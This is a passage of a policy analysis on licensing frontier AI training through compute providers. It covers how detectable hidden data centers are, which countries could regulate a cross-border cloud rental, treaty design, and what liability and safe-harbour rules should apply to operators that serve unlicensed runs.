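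Military projects would fall under a rule on cloud rentals only if they used commercial clouds. Some do; the US Defense Department, for instance, buys cloud services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. But secrecy laws might forbid a provider from telling an international body about a classified training run. Epoch AI's ownership figures don't separate military clusters from others, and its China category covers companies based there, not the Chinese government.

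Governments may demand an exemption for military clusters. That would leave a very large gap, because a government could move any project refused a licence onto an exempt cluster. As a compromise, the location checks described earlier might let other countries verify where the chips are without seeing what they are used for. This would be less intrusive than admitting a rival's inspectors, but Scher and Thiergart warn that it depends on the chip's private key staying secret. Anyone who extracted the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else.

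### How large a cluster could someone hide?

An operator that doesn't declare its cluster can still be caught if the site is big enough. Koopmanschap and Barten's main physical clue is the cooling equipment, which stands out less at smaller sites.

| H100-equivalents | Approximate power | What is visible outside | How unusual it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers on a building of about 2,000 square metres | Only 3% of US commercial buildings up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower |
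| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels and supermarkets use the same equipment |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 43% of US commercial buildings have similar units |

The claim that satellites reliably find data centers above about 10 megawatts rests on a single analysis, Joshua Clymer's 2025 test of a classifier that looks for them. The classifier found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts. The sample apparently had no sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the real limit could be lower. Intelligence agencies may also have better methods than public researchers.

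Even so, a 10-megawatt limit is uncomfortably high. At 40% utilisation, 10,000 H100s could complete a 10^26 FLOP run in 292 days and a 10^25 FLOP run in 29 days. A developer could train faster by linking four sites the size of those in the earlier rental example, each below the limit.

Electricity records might reveal some smaller sites, because data centers use power steadily day and night and most commercial buildings don't. But cryptocurrency mines and some factories have the same pattern, and inspectors would need the utility's cooperation. They would also have many sites to sort through. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 10,000 to 30,000 data centers worldwide above 0.1 megawatts, compared with 335 to 1,325 above 10 megawatts.

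All this assumes the operator isn't trying to hide. If it is, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out secret sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think the upper end would be difficult. They estimate that roughly a million H100-equivalents would remain unaccounted for after more thorough tracing, enough for about 30 clusters of 32,500. But many of these chips may be in the ordinary data centers of little-known companies.

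Scher and Thiergart therefore trust tracking chips from the factory more than searching for secret data centers. Tracking would also detect a project divided among many small buildings, if its chips had been registered. It would help least with chips that left the supply chain before tracking started, and a licensing body would still have to rely on searches and informants to find those.

### What a cloud-only rule would reach

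On the December 2025 estimates, a rule limited to cloud rentals would have covered about half of the compute that the five largest US developers used, with a plausible range of about 40% to 60%. Of the seven developers in the table of clusters, only OpenAI and Anthropic depend mainly on rented chips.

Including China would probably lower the share. If Chinese developers used all 1.12 million H100-equivalents attributed to China for their own frontier work, which is surely an exaggeration, the rented share would fall from 48% to 40%. Their rentals abroad would raise it by an unknown amount. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government can't know how China uses compute without customer checks or something similar. Customer checks could show what Chinese developers rent, but not what they do on clusters they own.

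Enforcing licences through cloud providers would also change this share. Large developers already have commercial reasons to move between renting and owning, and a developer that expected to be refused a licence would have a strong reason to buy its own chips.

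## Can the check reach data centers in other countries?

A developer that expects to be refused a licence at home could rent chips in a country with no licensing law. Governments have several legal grounds for regulating what happens abroad, but other governments often dispute those grounds, and a company may be unable to obey one country's law without breaking another's.

Suppose a US cloud company owns a subsidiary that is registered in Malaysia and runs a cluster of 32,500 H100s there. An Indian developer rents the cluster for 90 days to train a model using 10^26 FLOP. Malaysia, the United States and India could each claim authority over the deal.

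### Four grounds for regulating the rental

Malaysia has the clearest claim to jurisdiction because the chips are on its territory. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) explains that international law lets a state regulate conduct that occurs on its territory or has substantial effects there. Malaysia can send inspectors, fine the subsidiary or have the electricity cut off. Other countries could argue that a dangerous model trained in Malaysia would affect them too, but this argument relies on harm that hasn't happened yet, and almost every government could make it.

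A state may also regulate its own citizens and companies when they act abroad. India could therefore require its developer to hold a licence wherever it trains, and the United States could regulate the parent company. The subsidiary is harder for the United States to reach, because a company usually has the nationality of the country where it is registered. If the parent ran the cluster itself through a local branch, US law could apply directly.

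The United States could instead order the parent to make the subsidiary comply. US sanctions on Cuba and Iran already cover foreign companies that Americans own or control. But the host country's courts may not cooperate. In 1965 the US Treasury told the manufacturer Fruehauf to make its French subsidiary cancel a delivery of trailers bound for China. The subsidiary's French directors went to court, and the court appointed an administrator to run the company and complete the delivery.

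A cloud company may have more control over its subsidiary than Fruehauf did. If staff in the United States run the software that gives customers access, they can lock the Indian developer out without help from Malaysia. A Malaysian court could put an administrator in charge of the building, but the administrator might not be able to restore the service.

The fourth ground is control of the technology. US export rules still apply to American chips after they leave the country, whoever owns them. The United States could therefore make licence checks a condition of using Nvidia chips in Malaysia, which would bind a Malaysian-owned operator as well as the American subsidiary. This is the most far-reaching of the four grounds, and other governments probably resent it most.

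### From Microsoft's Irish server to Huawei's chips

In December 2013 a US judge issued a warrant for the emails in a Microsoft account. Microsoft stored the emails in Dublin and refused to hand them over. In 2016 a federal appeals court agreed with Microsoft that the law behind the warrant did not apply to data stored abroad. The Supreme Court heard the government's appeal in February 2018, but Congress changed the law before the court ruled.

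The new law, the CLOUD Act, requires providers under US jurisdiction to produce data they control, wherever they store it. The government then obtained a new warrant, which left the Supreme Court nothing to decide in *United States v. Microsoft*, and the Court dismissed the case in April 2018. The case shows why a licensing law should say explicitly that it applies abroad, since US courts generally presume that a statute doesn't unless Congress clearly indicates otherwise.

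The CLOUD Act could help investigators get the Malaysian subsidiary's records in a criminal case, but it gives them no power to make the subsidiary refuse a customer. The Act does offer one model for handling conflicts of law. A provider can ask a court to cancel or change an order if obeying it would risk breaking the law of a country that has a data-sharing agreement with the United States under the Act, such as Britain or Australia. The customer must also be a foreigner living outside the United States.

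Export controls have had a larger effect on foreign companies. Under the foreign direct product rule, US controls can cover goods made entirely abroad if the manufacturer used certain American technology, software or equipment. In 2020 BIS extended the rule to chips made for the Chinese company Huawei. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC depended on American equipment and stopped supplying Huawei that September. BIS later imposed a $300 million penalty on the US company Seagate and its Singapore affiliate for selling Huawei hard drives covered by the rule.

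The rule is still vulnerable to intermediaries. In 2024 analysts found a TSMC-made chip in a Huawei AI processor, and TSMC stopped shipments to another Chinese customer whose chip matched it.

The Remote Access Rule relies on the same kind of authority over technology. US export rules ordinarily do not apply to foreign-made products with little enough American content. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, this exemption does not cover servers with controlled American chips if the manufacturer knows a data center will use them in a way the Remote Access Rule restricts.

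The rule would probably not stop the Indian developer, which has no restricted owners or clients. But the United States could use the same authority to require a training licence, if Congress or the courts accepted such a broad use of export controls.

### Laws that forbid companies to obey

Governments that object to foreign rules sometimes make it illegal to follow them. The European Union did this in 1996 with its blocking statute, *Council Regulation (EC) No 2271/96*. Article 5 forbids EU companies from complying with certain foreign laws, "whether directly or through a subsidiary or other intermediary person". A company can apply for permission to comply if it would otherwise suffer serious damage.

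The ban covers only the laws listed in its annex, which are US sanctions on Cuba and Iran, so it doesn't prevent a European data center from following US chip rules. To protect its operators' customers from an American licensing law, the EU would have to add that law to the annex.

In the leading case on the statute, Bank Melli, which belongs to the Iranian state, sued Deutsche Telekom for ending its contracts to supply services to the bank's German branch. Telekom ended them less than two weeks after renewed US sanctions took effect in November 2018, according to Plesner's *First ruling on the EU Blocking Statute against US secondary sanctions* (2021). The Telekom group earned about half its revenue in the United States, so it stood to lose much more from US penalties than from losing one customer.

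The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union, ruled on the case in December 2021. According to its press release, *The prohibition imposed by EU law on complying with secondary sanctions* (2021), a customer can rely on the ban in a civil case even if no US authority gave the company a specific order. But the ban must not cause the company disproportionate economic loss. The court left the German judges to weigh that loss and told them to consider that Telekom had apparently not asked for permission to comply.

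The court also held that a company may end a contract without giving a reason, but if the evidence suggests that it did so to comply with a blocked law, the company must prove that it had another motive. Steptoe's *First Court of Justice judgment to interpret EU Blocking Statute* describes the ruling as more nuanced than the advice of the court's Advocate General, who took a broader view of companies' duties.

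This leaves a compute operator a lot of room to obey the United States. It can say that it has no spare chips, which a rejected customer would struggle to disprove. An operator with a large American business can also argue that losing that business would be disproportionate. Even an operator with no American customers might argue this if it couldn't replace its American chips.

China has two laws of this kind. Its commerce ministry's blocking rules of January 2021 cover foreign laws that restrict trade between Chinese companies and third countries. The ministry can forbid companies to comply with such a law, and companies that lose money because someone complied can sue for compensation. The International Bar Association's *Counteracting unjustified extraterritorial jurisdiction* notes that the rules also affect foreign companies' subsidiaries in China.

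China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of June 2021 forbids any organisation or individual to carry out, or help carry out, discriminatory foreign measures against Chinese citizens and companies. In May 2025, the US Bureau of Industry and Security warned that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips could violate US export rules. Within days, China's commerce ministry replied that anyone who implemented or assisted the US measures could be breaking the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law.

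Suppose the customer in Malaysia is Chinese and has no licence under a US law that China considers discriminatory. If the subsidiary rents it the cluster, the United States can penalise the parent, but if the subsidiary refuses, the customer can sue in a Chinese court. A cloud company with large sales in the United States and few assets in China would presumably refuse, while one with a large Chinese business might have no safe choice.

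Reporting can create a similar conflict even when everyone agrees on the refusal, because privacy or secrecy laws may prevent operators from sending some of the required information abroad. The EU's Court of Justice has struck down two successive arrangements for transferring personal data to the United States. Heim and colleagues suggest that US providers could report to the customer's own government, if that country is an ally with suitable rules, and that this government could then share some of the information with the US government.

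Other countries have reason to worry about how governments would use such access. Heim and colleagues cite China's 2017 National Intelligence Law, which requires Chinese companies to assist the intelligence services on request. They also report that in 2022 the US government used its foreign-intelligence powers to order Microsoft to give it access to at least 42,000 accounts.

### Where the data centers are

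The value of each legal ground depends on where the chips are and who runs them. In *Compute North vs. Compute South*, Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins counted the cloud regions (groups of connected data centers in one area) of three American and three Chinese providers in October 2023. They found 187 regions in 39 countries, but only 101, in 30 countries, offered the AI chips included in the census.

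China had 27 of these 101 regions and the United States had 22, but the American regions had better chips. Eight of them offered the H100, the most powerful of the chips studied, and the only other region that did was in the Netherlands. The one Malaysian region with AI chips offered only the V100, a model from 2017.

ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that a later Oxford census found 132 cloud regions with AI chips in 33 countries. The United States had 26, China 22 and the EU 27. The combined share of the United States and China fell from 49% to 36%, but part of that change comes from counting more companies, because the later census added three European providers. Nine of the 33 countries had only chips suited to running finished models.

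Neither census measured how many chips each region holds, which can range from a few to tens of thousands, and providers keep those numbers secret. The censuses also leave out private clusters, which supply much of the compute used by leading developers. The censuses are therefore a better guide to which governments have some territorial control over cloud computing than to how much each controls.

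The countries that host data centers can change quickly. Malaysia had 117 approved data-center projects by November 2026, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026). Not all of these projects will hold AI chips, but Malaysia is now important enough to AI that the United States has written special licensing rules for it.

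Richardson and colleagues used public information up to the third quarter of 2024 to compile a list of 775 existing and planned data-center projects in 123 countries outside the United States. US companies operated 18% of the projects, but these made up 48% of the total value. Among projects with reported AI uses, the US share of value was 56%. Projects operated by Chinese companies made up 5% of the total value, though the researchers believe this figure is too low because information about China is scarce.

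They also cite an estimate that 54% of the world's computing capacity is in the United States. If American companies operate 48% of the remaining 46%, the United States has a claim based on territory or nationality to about 76% of the total. This figure is rough because it relies on project value as a measure of computing power and includes data centers that were not yet built. The American share may be larger, since Richardson and colleagues could not identify the operator for 36% of the value.

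### What a treaty would change

If Malaysia, India and the United States all joined a licensing agreement, each could accept a duty to regulate both operators on its territory and its own companies abroad. Malaysian law would then require the subsidiary to check the licence, and the subsidiary could refuse the developer without seeming to take orders from the US government.

The Chemical Weapons Convention requires each member to forbid people and companies on its territory from doing what the treaty bans, and to extend its criminal law to its own citizens anywhere in the world. The second duty does not cover companies. An AI agreement would have to extend that duty to them, and state whether it includes their foreign subsidiaries.

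Two governments would then have authority over the same cluster, so they would need to agree who acts first. The host country seems the better choice, because it can inspect the site and its courts can hear a dispute. The parent company's home country could step in if the host failed to act. Members should also recognise each other's licences, or the Indian developer might need three for one training run. They would also have to promise not to use blocking laws against refusals that the agreement requires.

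These rules would remove the conflict only between member countries. The next table shows what would happen to the Malaysian rental if some of the three countries did not join.

| Countries outside the agreement | Who could still require a licence | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysia, the host | The United States through the parent, and India through the developer | Malaysia may keep inspectors out or forbid the subsidiary to refuse |
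| United States, the operator's home | Malaysia and India | The parent may withhold records or offer the developer a cluster in the United States |
| India, the customer's home | Malaysia and the United States | No Indian regulator can issue the licence |
| Malaysia and the United States | India | The operator has no duty to check |
| All three | Other members, through their control of chips or equipment | They may have little influence once the chips are in place |

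A member would have authority over the operator if either the host country or the operator's home country had joined. That makes US membership especially valuable. If every country except the United States joined, members would have territorial authority over about 46% of the world's computing capacity, but US companies would run roughly half of that capacity. The US government could order those companies not to cooperate, and their host governments would face the same kind of conflict that the blocking laws create.

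The conditions on chip sales described earlier could extend an agreement to data centers in non-member countries. The host government wouldn't need to sign the agreement, but it could block the conditions by making compliance illegal or refusing the inspectors visas.

### Customers from countries that stay out

If India didn't join, the operator would need to know how to treat a customer with no national regulator to apply to. The agreement could exclude all such developers from frontier-scale compute. Or it could let them apply to the host country's regulator or the international body, on the same terms as everyone else.

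Scher and colleagues favour restricting cloud access for countries outside their proposed agreement. Heim and colleagues discuss a milder "club approach", in which countries would get advanced chips only if they adopted the oversight rules. The Chemical Weapons Convention is again a precedent, since it has barred its members from trading certain chemicals with non-members since 2000. Almost every country has joined the convention, although the trade ban was only one of many reasons for joining.

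Exclusion would give governments a reason to join and stop them from benefiting from the agreement without accepting its duties. But it would also punish developers for their government's decision. Some would build their own clusters or turn to operators in other non-member countries, where the licensing body would know even less about their work. Heim and colleagues warn that the club approach could harm the US chip industry and would work only while the United States and its partners kept their lead in advanced chips.

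Much depends on whether China joins. If it stayed out, excluded developers could turn to Huawei for chips and to Chinese companies for cloud services. If both China and the United States joined, a non-member would struggle to find any large supplier. Exclusion would then be a powerful threat, which would also make it harder to justify against a small country that had little say in the rules.

It seems better to let developers from non-member countries apply for a licence than to exclude them, provided they train on a cluster in a member country and accept the same monitoring. The licensing body would then learn about training runs that exclusion might drive elsewhere. Non-member governments would still have a reason to join, because their own data centers couldn't host licensed runs. Smaller orders should need no licence, regardless of the customer's nationality, so most businesses and universities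 in non-member countries would notice no difference.

### Competing for data centers

A country might stay out of an agreement to attract investment. Heim and colleagues compare this to Ireland's use of low corporate taxes to attract multinational companies. Training is particularly easy to move. Lehdonvirta and colleagues' interviewees said that developers could usually send training work to the United States without much loss of performance, whereas a voice assistant may respond too slowly if its servers are far from its users. A developer looking for weaker rules could therefore train in one country and serve its customers from another.

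Host countries have large investments at stake. Malaysia approved RM123.5 billion of data-center and cloud investment in the first nine months of 2026, more than a third of its total approved investment, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*. Outlook India's *Trump AI Data Centre Tax Threat* puts India's planned data-center investment at nearly $160 billion. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that countries behind the technological frontier may care more about adopting AI quickly than about having an independent AI industry.

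They also need chips, so they won't necessarily offer weak rules. Malaysia's second finance minister responded to the new US restrictions in November by saying "We will comply". The government also promised to tell data centers not to serve companies that the United States had blacklisted. The bank CIMB estimated that the restrictions could reduce Malaysia's economic growth in 2027 by 0.19 percentage points in the worst case, but losing access to Nvidia would probably cost the country more.

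Malaysia can't yet check much itself. Its trade ministry had no details of operators' customers in China, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule*. Operators had never been required to disclose them, and an analyst said most had signed confidentiality agreements. Malaysia plans to make data centers declare their electricity use and the American-controlled chips they import, and expects to put a data-center bill before Parliament in 2027. Lehdonvirta and colleagues note that Norway already requires operators to register and give basic details of their capacity and workloads.

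US policy could also reduce how many foreign data centers American companies run. On 20 November 2026, President Trump threatened a "tremendous tax" on US companies that build data centers abroad and said he wouldn't allow a proposed one in Finland. He admitted that he hadn't yet told his officials (Mollman, 2026, *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas*). He gave no tax rate, timetable or legal basis, and IBTimes UK points out that the power to tax belongs to Congress (2026, *Donald Trump Wants To Ban Us Firms From Building Overseas Data Centres*).

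If the threat became law, more of the world's compute might end up in the United States, where Washington's authority is hardest to dispute. But many foreign customers would still need local data centers, because of network delays or rules on where companies may store data. Local or Chinese operators could build those. The United States would then have no American parent company to give orders to and would have to rely on its control of the chips, which would work only if the operators still bought American ones.

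## What should operators be liable for when a check fails?

Suppose an unlicensed developer steals a licensed company's private key, forges its corporate documents and rents 32,500 H100s in its name for 90 days. The licence is genuine and the signature test succeeds, so the training run goes ahead and finishes. When the real licensee tries to start its own run, it finds its allowance used up. The licensing body will want to penalise the impostor if it can find them. Whether it should also penalise the operator depends on what the agreement makes operators liable for.

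Under strict liability, an operator breaks the rules simply by supplying computing power for an unlicensed run. Under a knowledge standard, it is liable only if it knew or should have known that something was wrong. Under a procedural standard, it is liable only if it skipped a required step.

| What the operator did | Strict liability | Knew or should have known | Skipped a prescribed step |
|---|---|---|---|
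| Followed every step and saw nothing odd | Liable | Not liable | Not liable |
| Followed every step, but ignored the fact that an unrelated company paid the bills | Liable | Probably liable | Not liable, unless the steps include following up warning signs |
| Skipped the signature test, which the impostor would have passed anyway | Liable | Probably not liable | Liable |
| Knew who the customer really was, and completed the paperwork | Liable | Liable | Not liable, if only the steps count |

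Strict liability is the easiest standard to enforce, because the licensing body doesn't have to prove what anyone at the company knew. It also gives operators a reason to invent precautions that no regulator has thought of. The economist Steven Shavell argued in 1980 that strict liability also makes a company consider whether to take on a risky activity at all, whereas under a fault standard a careful company can ignore the risk that remains. But under strict liability an operator would weigh that risk against its own profit, not against the value of the customer's research, so it might turn away too many customers.

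A procedural standard is predictable and cheap to follow, but evaders can read the list of steps and prepare for each one. The last row of the table also shows that the standard isn't enough on its own, since an operator could knowingly help an unlicensed customer while keeping perfect records.

### Strict in law, lenient in amount

US sanctions law uses strict liability for civil penalties, so a company can be penalised even if it didn't know that a customer was in a sanctioned place. According to Morrison Foerster's *OFAC Year-in-Review 2021 Part II*, the companies OFAC penalised in 2021 included a provider of cloud-based software, a virtual currency processor and an online money transmitter. Many of the penalised companies hadn't known that their customers or end users were in sanctioned places.

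The law allows a civil penalty of up to $377,700 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, according to CustomsMobile's copy of the regulations. A wilful breach is a crime punishable by a fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison. The civil penalty figure dates from January 2025. It was not raised for 2026 because a government shutdown left no inflation data from which to calculate an increase, according to Baker McKenzie's *US Inflation Adjustment for Federal Civil Monetary Penalties Nixed for 2026*.

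OFAC does consider fault when it sets the penalty. Under its *Economic Sanctions Enforcement Guidelines* (2009), officials first decide whether a case is "egregious", giving most weight to whether the company acted wilfully or recklessly and what it knew. They then ask whether the company reported the breach itself. If OFAC treated a $140 million compute contract (the estimated price of the rental above) as one violation, the starting penalties under its current figures would be as follows.

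| | Operator reported it first | Operator did not |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary case | $188,850 | $377,700 |
| Egregious case | $140 million | $280 million |

The highest figure is almost 1,500 times the lowest. OFAC can adjust the amount for other factors, such as the quality of the company's compliance programme at the time of the violation and what the company did to fix the problem. It usually reduces the amount by up to 25% for a first violation, and by 25% to 40% for a company that didn't itself report the breach but cooperated substantially.

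Settlements can be far below the maximum. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *$11.8 Million Penalty for Years-Long Sanctions Violations* describes a US company that settled more than 12,000 apparent violations for about 0.2% of the $5.2 billion OFAC could have demanded. At the other extreme, Mondaq reports that OFAC fined GVA Capital, a San Francisco venture capital firm, almost $216 million in June 2025 after concluding that it had knowingly managed an investment for a sanctioned Russian.

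Companies that missed warning signs fall between these cases. Adani Enterprises, an Indian conglomerate, agreed in May to pay $275 million over gas that a Dubai trader had presented as Omani and Iraqi. According to OFAC (2026), red flags should have alerted Adani that the gas came from Iran. An operator that ignored an unexplained payer would be in a similar position.

### Export rules and California's bill

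US export law uses both strict liability and a knowledge standard, and so does the Remote Access Rule. Anyone who ships H100s to Malaysia without the required licence can face a civil penalty regardless of fault. But the rule on data centers that serve restricted companies applies only if the supplier has "knowledge" that the data center serves them, which includes being aware that this is highly probable. National Law Review says BIS expects suppliers to keep records of the data center's customer checks as evidence that they had no such knowledge.

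BIS's civil maximum is similar to OFAC's: the greater of $374,474 or twice the value of the transaction. If BIS treated a change of customer as a transfer of the chips, that value might be the price of the hardware rather than the rent. For 32,500 H100s, the price would be about $1 billion and the maximum penalty about $2 billion.

California's vetoed bill, SB 1047, came closest to the procedural standard. It would have required operators to have written procedures for checking customers and to retain records of their actions for seven years. An operator deceived despite good procedures would have had a strong defence. One that broke these rules would have faced a civil penalty of up to $50,000 for a first violation and $100,000 for later ones, capped at $10 million for a related series.

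The bill set much higher penalties for violations that caused injury, property damage or an imminent threat to public safety, up to 10% of the market price of the compute used to train the model, or 30% for a repeat violation. On a $140 million training run, that would have been $14 million or $42 million. The operator's first penalty would have been less than 0.04% of its revenue from the same run, although the state could also have sought damages or a court order.

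### A bank that knew

The French bank BNP Paribas would be liable under any sensible standard. According to the Justice Department's *BNP Paribas Agrees to Plead Guilty and to Pay $8.9 Billion*, between 2004 and 2012 the bank knowingly moved more than $8.8 billion through the US financial system for sanctioned Sudanese, Iranian and Cuban clients. It used other banks as intermediaries to hide Sudanese clients. In August 2005, one of its compliance officers warned colleagues that nine Arab banks among its clients did nothing except clear dollars for Sudanese banks.

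When US banks blocked some Cuban payments in 2006, BNP removed the references to Cuba and sent the money again as a lump sum. It kept breaking the law after its lawyers told it to stop, and some of its Iranian business continued for nearly two years after the bank began an internal investigation and promised to cooperate.

In 2014 BNP agreed to plead guilty and pay $8.97 billion, consisting of an $8.83 billion forfeiture and a $140 million fine. OFAC's penalty of $963 million counted towards that total. Banks earn a small fraction of the value of a payment, so the forfeiture must have far exceeded BNP's profit on these payments. New York's financial regulator also required 13 employees to leave, including the group's chief operating officer, and for a year barred the business lines most involved from clearing dollars through the bank's New York branch and other affiliates.

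An operator deceived by a false identity is in much the same position as the US banks that passed on payments BNP Paribas had disguised. A data center that asks a customer to sign through a less conspicuous company, as one in Malaysia reportedly did, is closer to BNP Paribas.

### How large does the fine have to be?

A company that considers only money will break a rule if it gains more from doing so than it expects to lose:

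expected penalty = probability of detection × fine

Suppose the operator knows that its customer has no licence. The contract brings in $140 million, of which, say, 20% ($28 million) is profit. The table compares several possible fines.

| Fine | Expected penalty at 10% detection | Expected penalty at 50% detection | Detection needed to outweigh $28 million profit | Detection needed to outweigh $140 million revenue |
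|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 (SB 1047, first violation) | $5,000 | $25,000 | Impossible | Impossible |
| $10 million (SB 1047, limit for a related series) | $1 million | $5 million | Impossible | Impossible |
| $280 million (twice the contract) | $28 million | $140 million | 10% | 50% |
| $1.4 billion (ten times the contract) | $140 million | $700 million | 2% | 10% |

Profit is the better comparison if the operator can save on electricity and staff by leaving the chips idle. The gain from breaking the rule is even smaller if another customer would have rented the chips at nearly the same price. An operator that has bought chips for one large customer and has nobody else to rent them to may care about the whole $140 million.

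Nobody knows how likely offenders are to be caught. The experiments described earlier measured how well software recognises training, but a complicit operator could falsify the readings. Inspectors, whistleblowers and the shared ledger would raise the odds by an unknown amount. A fine of twice the contract's value would work only if at least half of offenders were caught, which argues for a much higher maximum in deliberate cases. Losing future chip supplies could deter operators more than a fine.

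The fine must be large enough to make careful checks worth paying for, even for an operator that intends to comply. Suppose a thorough investigation costs $200,000 and reduces the chance of serving an impostor from 2% to 0.5%. If the licensing body would detect half of such cases and fine the operator $280 million each time, the investigation saves $2.1 million in expected penalties. If the fine is $377,700, the investigation saves less than $3,000, and an operator that considers only fines would not pay for it.

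### Why careful firms refuse innocent customers

Large fines can also lead operators to turn away honest customers. Suppose a young company wants a contract that would earn the operator $500,000 in profit, and the operator thinks there is a 1% chance that the company is a front for a larger, unlicensed project. With a fine of $280 million and a 50% chance of detection, the expected penalty is $1.4 million. The operator does better to refuse, even though the customer is 99% likely to be honest.

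Banks call this de-risking. In *On the Global Retreat of Correspondent Banks* (2020), Rice, von Peter and Boar of the Bank for International Settlements found that the number of active correspondent banks fell by about 20% between 2011 and 2018, while the value of payments grew. Banks withdrew more from countries with poor governance or weak controls on illicit finance. In a World Bank survey published in 2015, three-quarters of large international banks reported reducing their correspondent relationships.

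The same thing happens to individual customers. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2018 that about 80% of banks along the border with Mexico had closed accounts because of money-laundering risk. A 2017 study for the Charity & Security Network, which represents non-profit groups, found that two-thirds of US charities working abroad had trouble with their banks. Delayed transfers and higher fees were much more common than closed accounts.

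These figures don't isolate the effect of strict liability. Many of the banks were worried about money-laundering rules, which use other standards, and some of the accounts probably deserved to be closed. The US Treasury concluded in 2023 that profitability was the main factor in de-risking. That fits the example above, because compliance costs and possible fines matter most when a customer brings in little money, so a bank will drop a simple client that pays little even while it investigates a complicated one that pays well.

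Compute operators would probably refuse start-ups without a track record, developers from countries with poor company registers, and resellers whose own customers are hard to identify. University groups with foreign partners might have trouble too. Some firms would avoid whole nationalities, as Nvidia's chip sellers reportedly did when they told cloud companies to drop Chinese customers. Even a valid licence might not help, since an operator might suspect that it was stolen. The largest developers would have the least trouble, because their contracts would be big enough to pay for extensive checks.

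Setting fines in proportion to the contract reduces the problem. If the young company's contract is worth $2.5 million in total, a fine of twice that amount, with the same odds, gives an expected penalty of $25,000, which is too small a risk to justify turning away $500,000. But proportionate fines would be too low for an operator that knowingly supplied one piece of a split training run, so the agreement should reserve the largest penalties for operators that act knowingly or recklessly.

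A sensible compromise would be to make the operator give up its profit from any unlicensed run, even if it was not at fault, and to fine it only if it knew or should have known that the run was unlicensed. Losing the profit would leave the operator no worse off than if it had refused the contract, so the risk of that loss would never be a reason to refuse. The operator also would not profit from being fooled by an impostor.

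### What a safe harbour should require

"Should have known" is a vague test for a company deciding whether to release $140 million worth of computing. A safe harbour would make the test more definite by protecting operators that followed prescribed steps. OFAC doesn't offer this kind of certainty. It encourages companies to design compliance programmes around their own risks, and counts a good programme in their favour. But in 2009 it rejected requests to promise that minor or isolated failures would go unpunished, or that a company with a reasonable programme would not be held responsible for "rogue employees".

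OFAC's rules cover businesses as different as banks and machinery exporters, so a single list of steps would be hard to write. A licensing body would deal with one kind of transaction and a few dozen large customers. The following terms adapt parts of the sanctions and export rules to that narrower task.

| Duty | What the operator does | What it keeps as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Identify | Establishes the customer's owners and clients, and confirms the order with the licensee through contact details in the register | Documents, and a note of who confirmed the order and when |
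| Verify | Queries the register, runs the signature test and reserves the allowance | The signed replies |
| Estimate | Calculates the most compute that each large unlicensed order could supply | The calculation and the customer's declared purpose |
| Monitor | Meters the run and investigates warning signs, such as an unexplained payer | Totals, alerts and the reason for closing each one |
| Stop | Cuts off access when the licence ends or the customer can't explain a serious mismatch | The time of the decision and of the shutdown |
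| Report | Sends a short notice within 24 hours and a full report within ten business days | Copies of both |

Confirming the order through the contact details in the register would probably have caught the impostor. The impostor had the licensee's private key and could forge paper documents, but to pass this check it would also have needed control of the licensee's telephones or an accomplice on the licensee's staff.

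The 24-hour limit applies to refusals, shutdowns and suspected breaches, so that the licensing body can warn other operators before a refused customer makes much progress. OFAC's 2009 guidelines set a penalty of up to $2,500 for a report less than 30 days late. That would be far too lenient here, because 32,500 H100s could finish a third of a 10^26 FLOP run in 30 days.

It seems reasonable for operators to keep contracts, licence replies and compute totals for seven years, the period in SB 1047. OFAC has required ten years since March 2025. Operators should delete detailed power readings much sooner.

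The operator should have to prove that it followed the steps, since it holds the records. It should lose its protection if:

- it knew that the run had no licence, or ignored a warning sign that a competent operator would have investigated
- it falsified or destroyed records, or helped the customer conceal its identity
- it reported late without good reason, or left out important facts
- its managers overruled compliance staff to keep the customer
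- it failed to repair a fault in its checks after learning of it

If the register wrongly confirms that a licence is valid, an operator that relies on that answer in good faith should be fully protected from liability. OFAC gives companies less protection, because it considers good-faith reliance on its advice only when deciding whether a company acted wilfully or recklessly.

Regulators also need to update the required steps without penalizing companies that followed the old ones. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) gave chip factories more procedures for complying with export rules, after requests from the public. Factories must presume that certain advanced chips are controlled data-center chips unless they can rebut the presumption in a way the bureau allows. The Remote Access Rule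 has now removed two of those ways for designers with certain foreign locations or owners, as National Law Review explains. A licensing body may need to make similar changes when evaders find a weakness, but it should judge each contract by the steps in force when the operator did its checks.

### Credit for owning up

OFAC's treatment of self-disclosure would need changing. OFAC gives a company no credit for reporting a breach if another company was required to report the same breach and did so, even if the other company reported it later. OFAC reasons that it would have found out anyway. It also gives no credit if a regulator suggested the disclosure, or if an employee went to OFAC without senior managers' approval.

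That reasoning suits payments that happened years ago, but a training run may still be in progress. Suppose operator B refuses an impostor and reports the attempt, and operator A discovers the same day that it has been serving the same impostor for a month. The licensing body needs A's report immediately, even though B's would eventually have led to A. Any operator that reports within 24 hours of its own discovery should therefore get the credit, even if another operator reported first.

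Some operators would report harmless mistakes to be safe. OFAC says it prefers this over-reporting to operators not reporting at all. A licensing body with few customers to monitor could take the same view, as long as it kept the reports secret and didn't treat each one as evidence against the customer.

### Operators that can't pay

An operator's duties should depend on the size of its cluster, not its number of staff. OFAC takes a company's size, finances and experience into account, which is fair to a small exporter, but a cloud company with 20 employees and 32,500 chips can do as much damage as Amazon could with the same cluster. An operator whose chips couldn't complete a frontier-scale run would only have to report its large rentals and identify the customers behind them.

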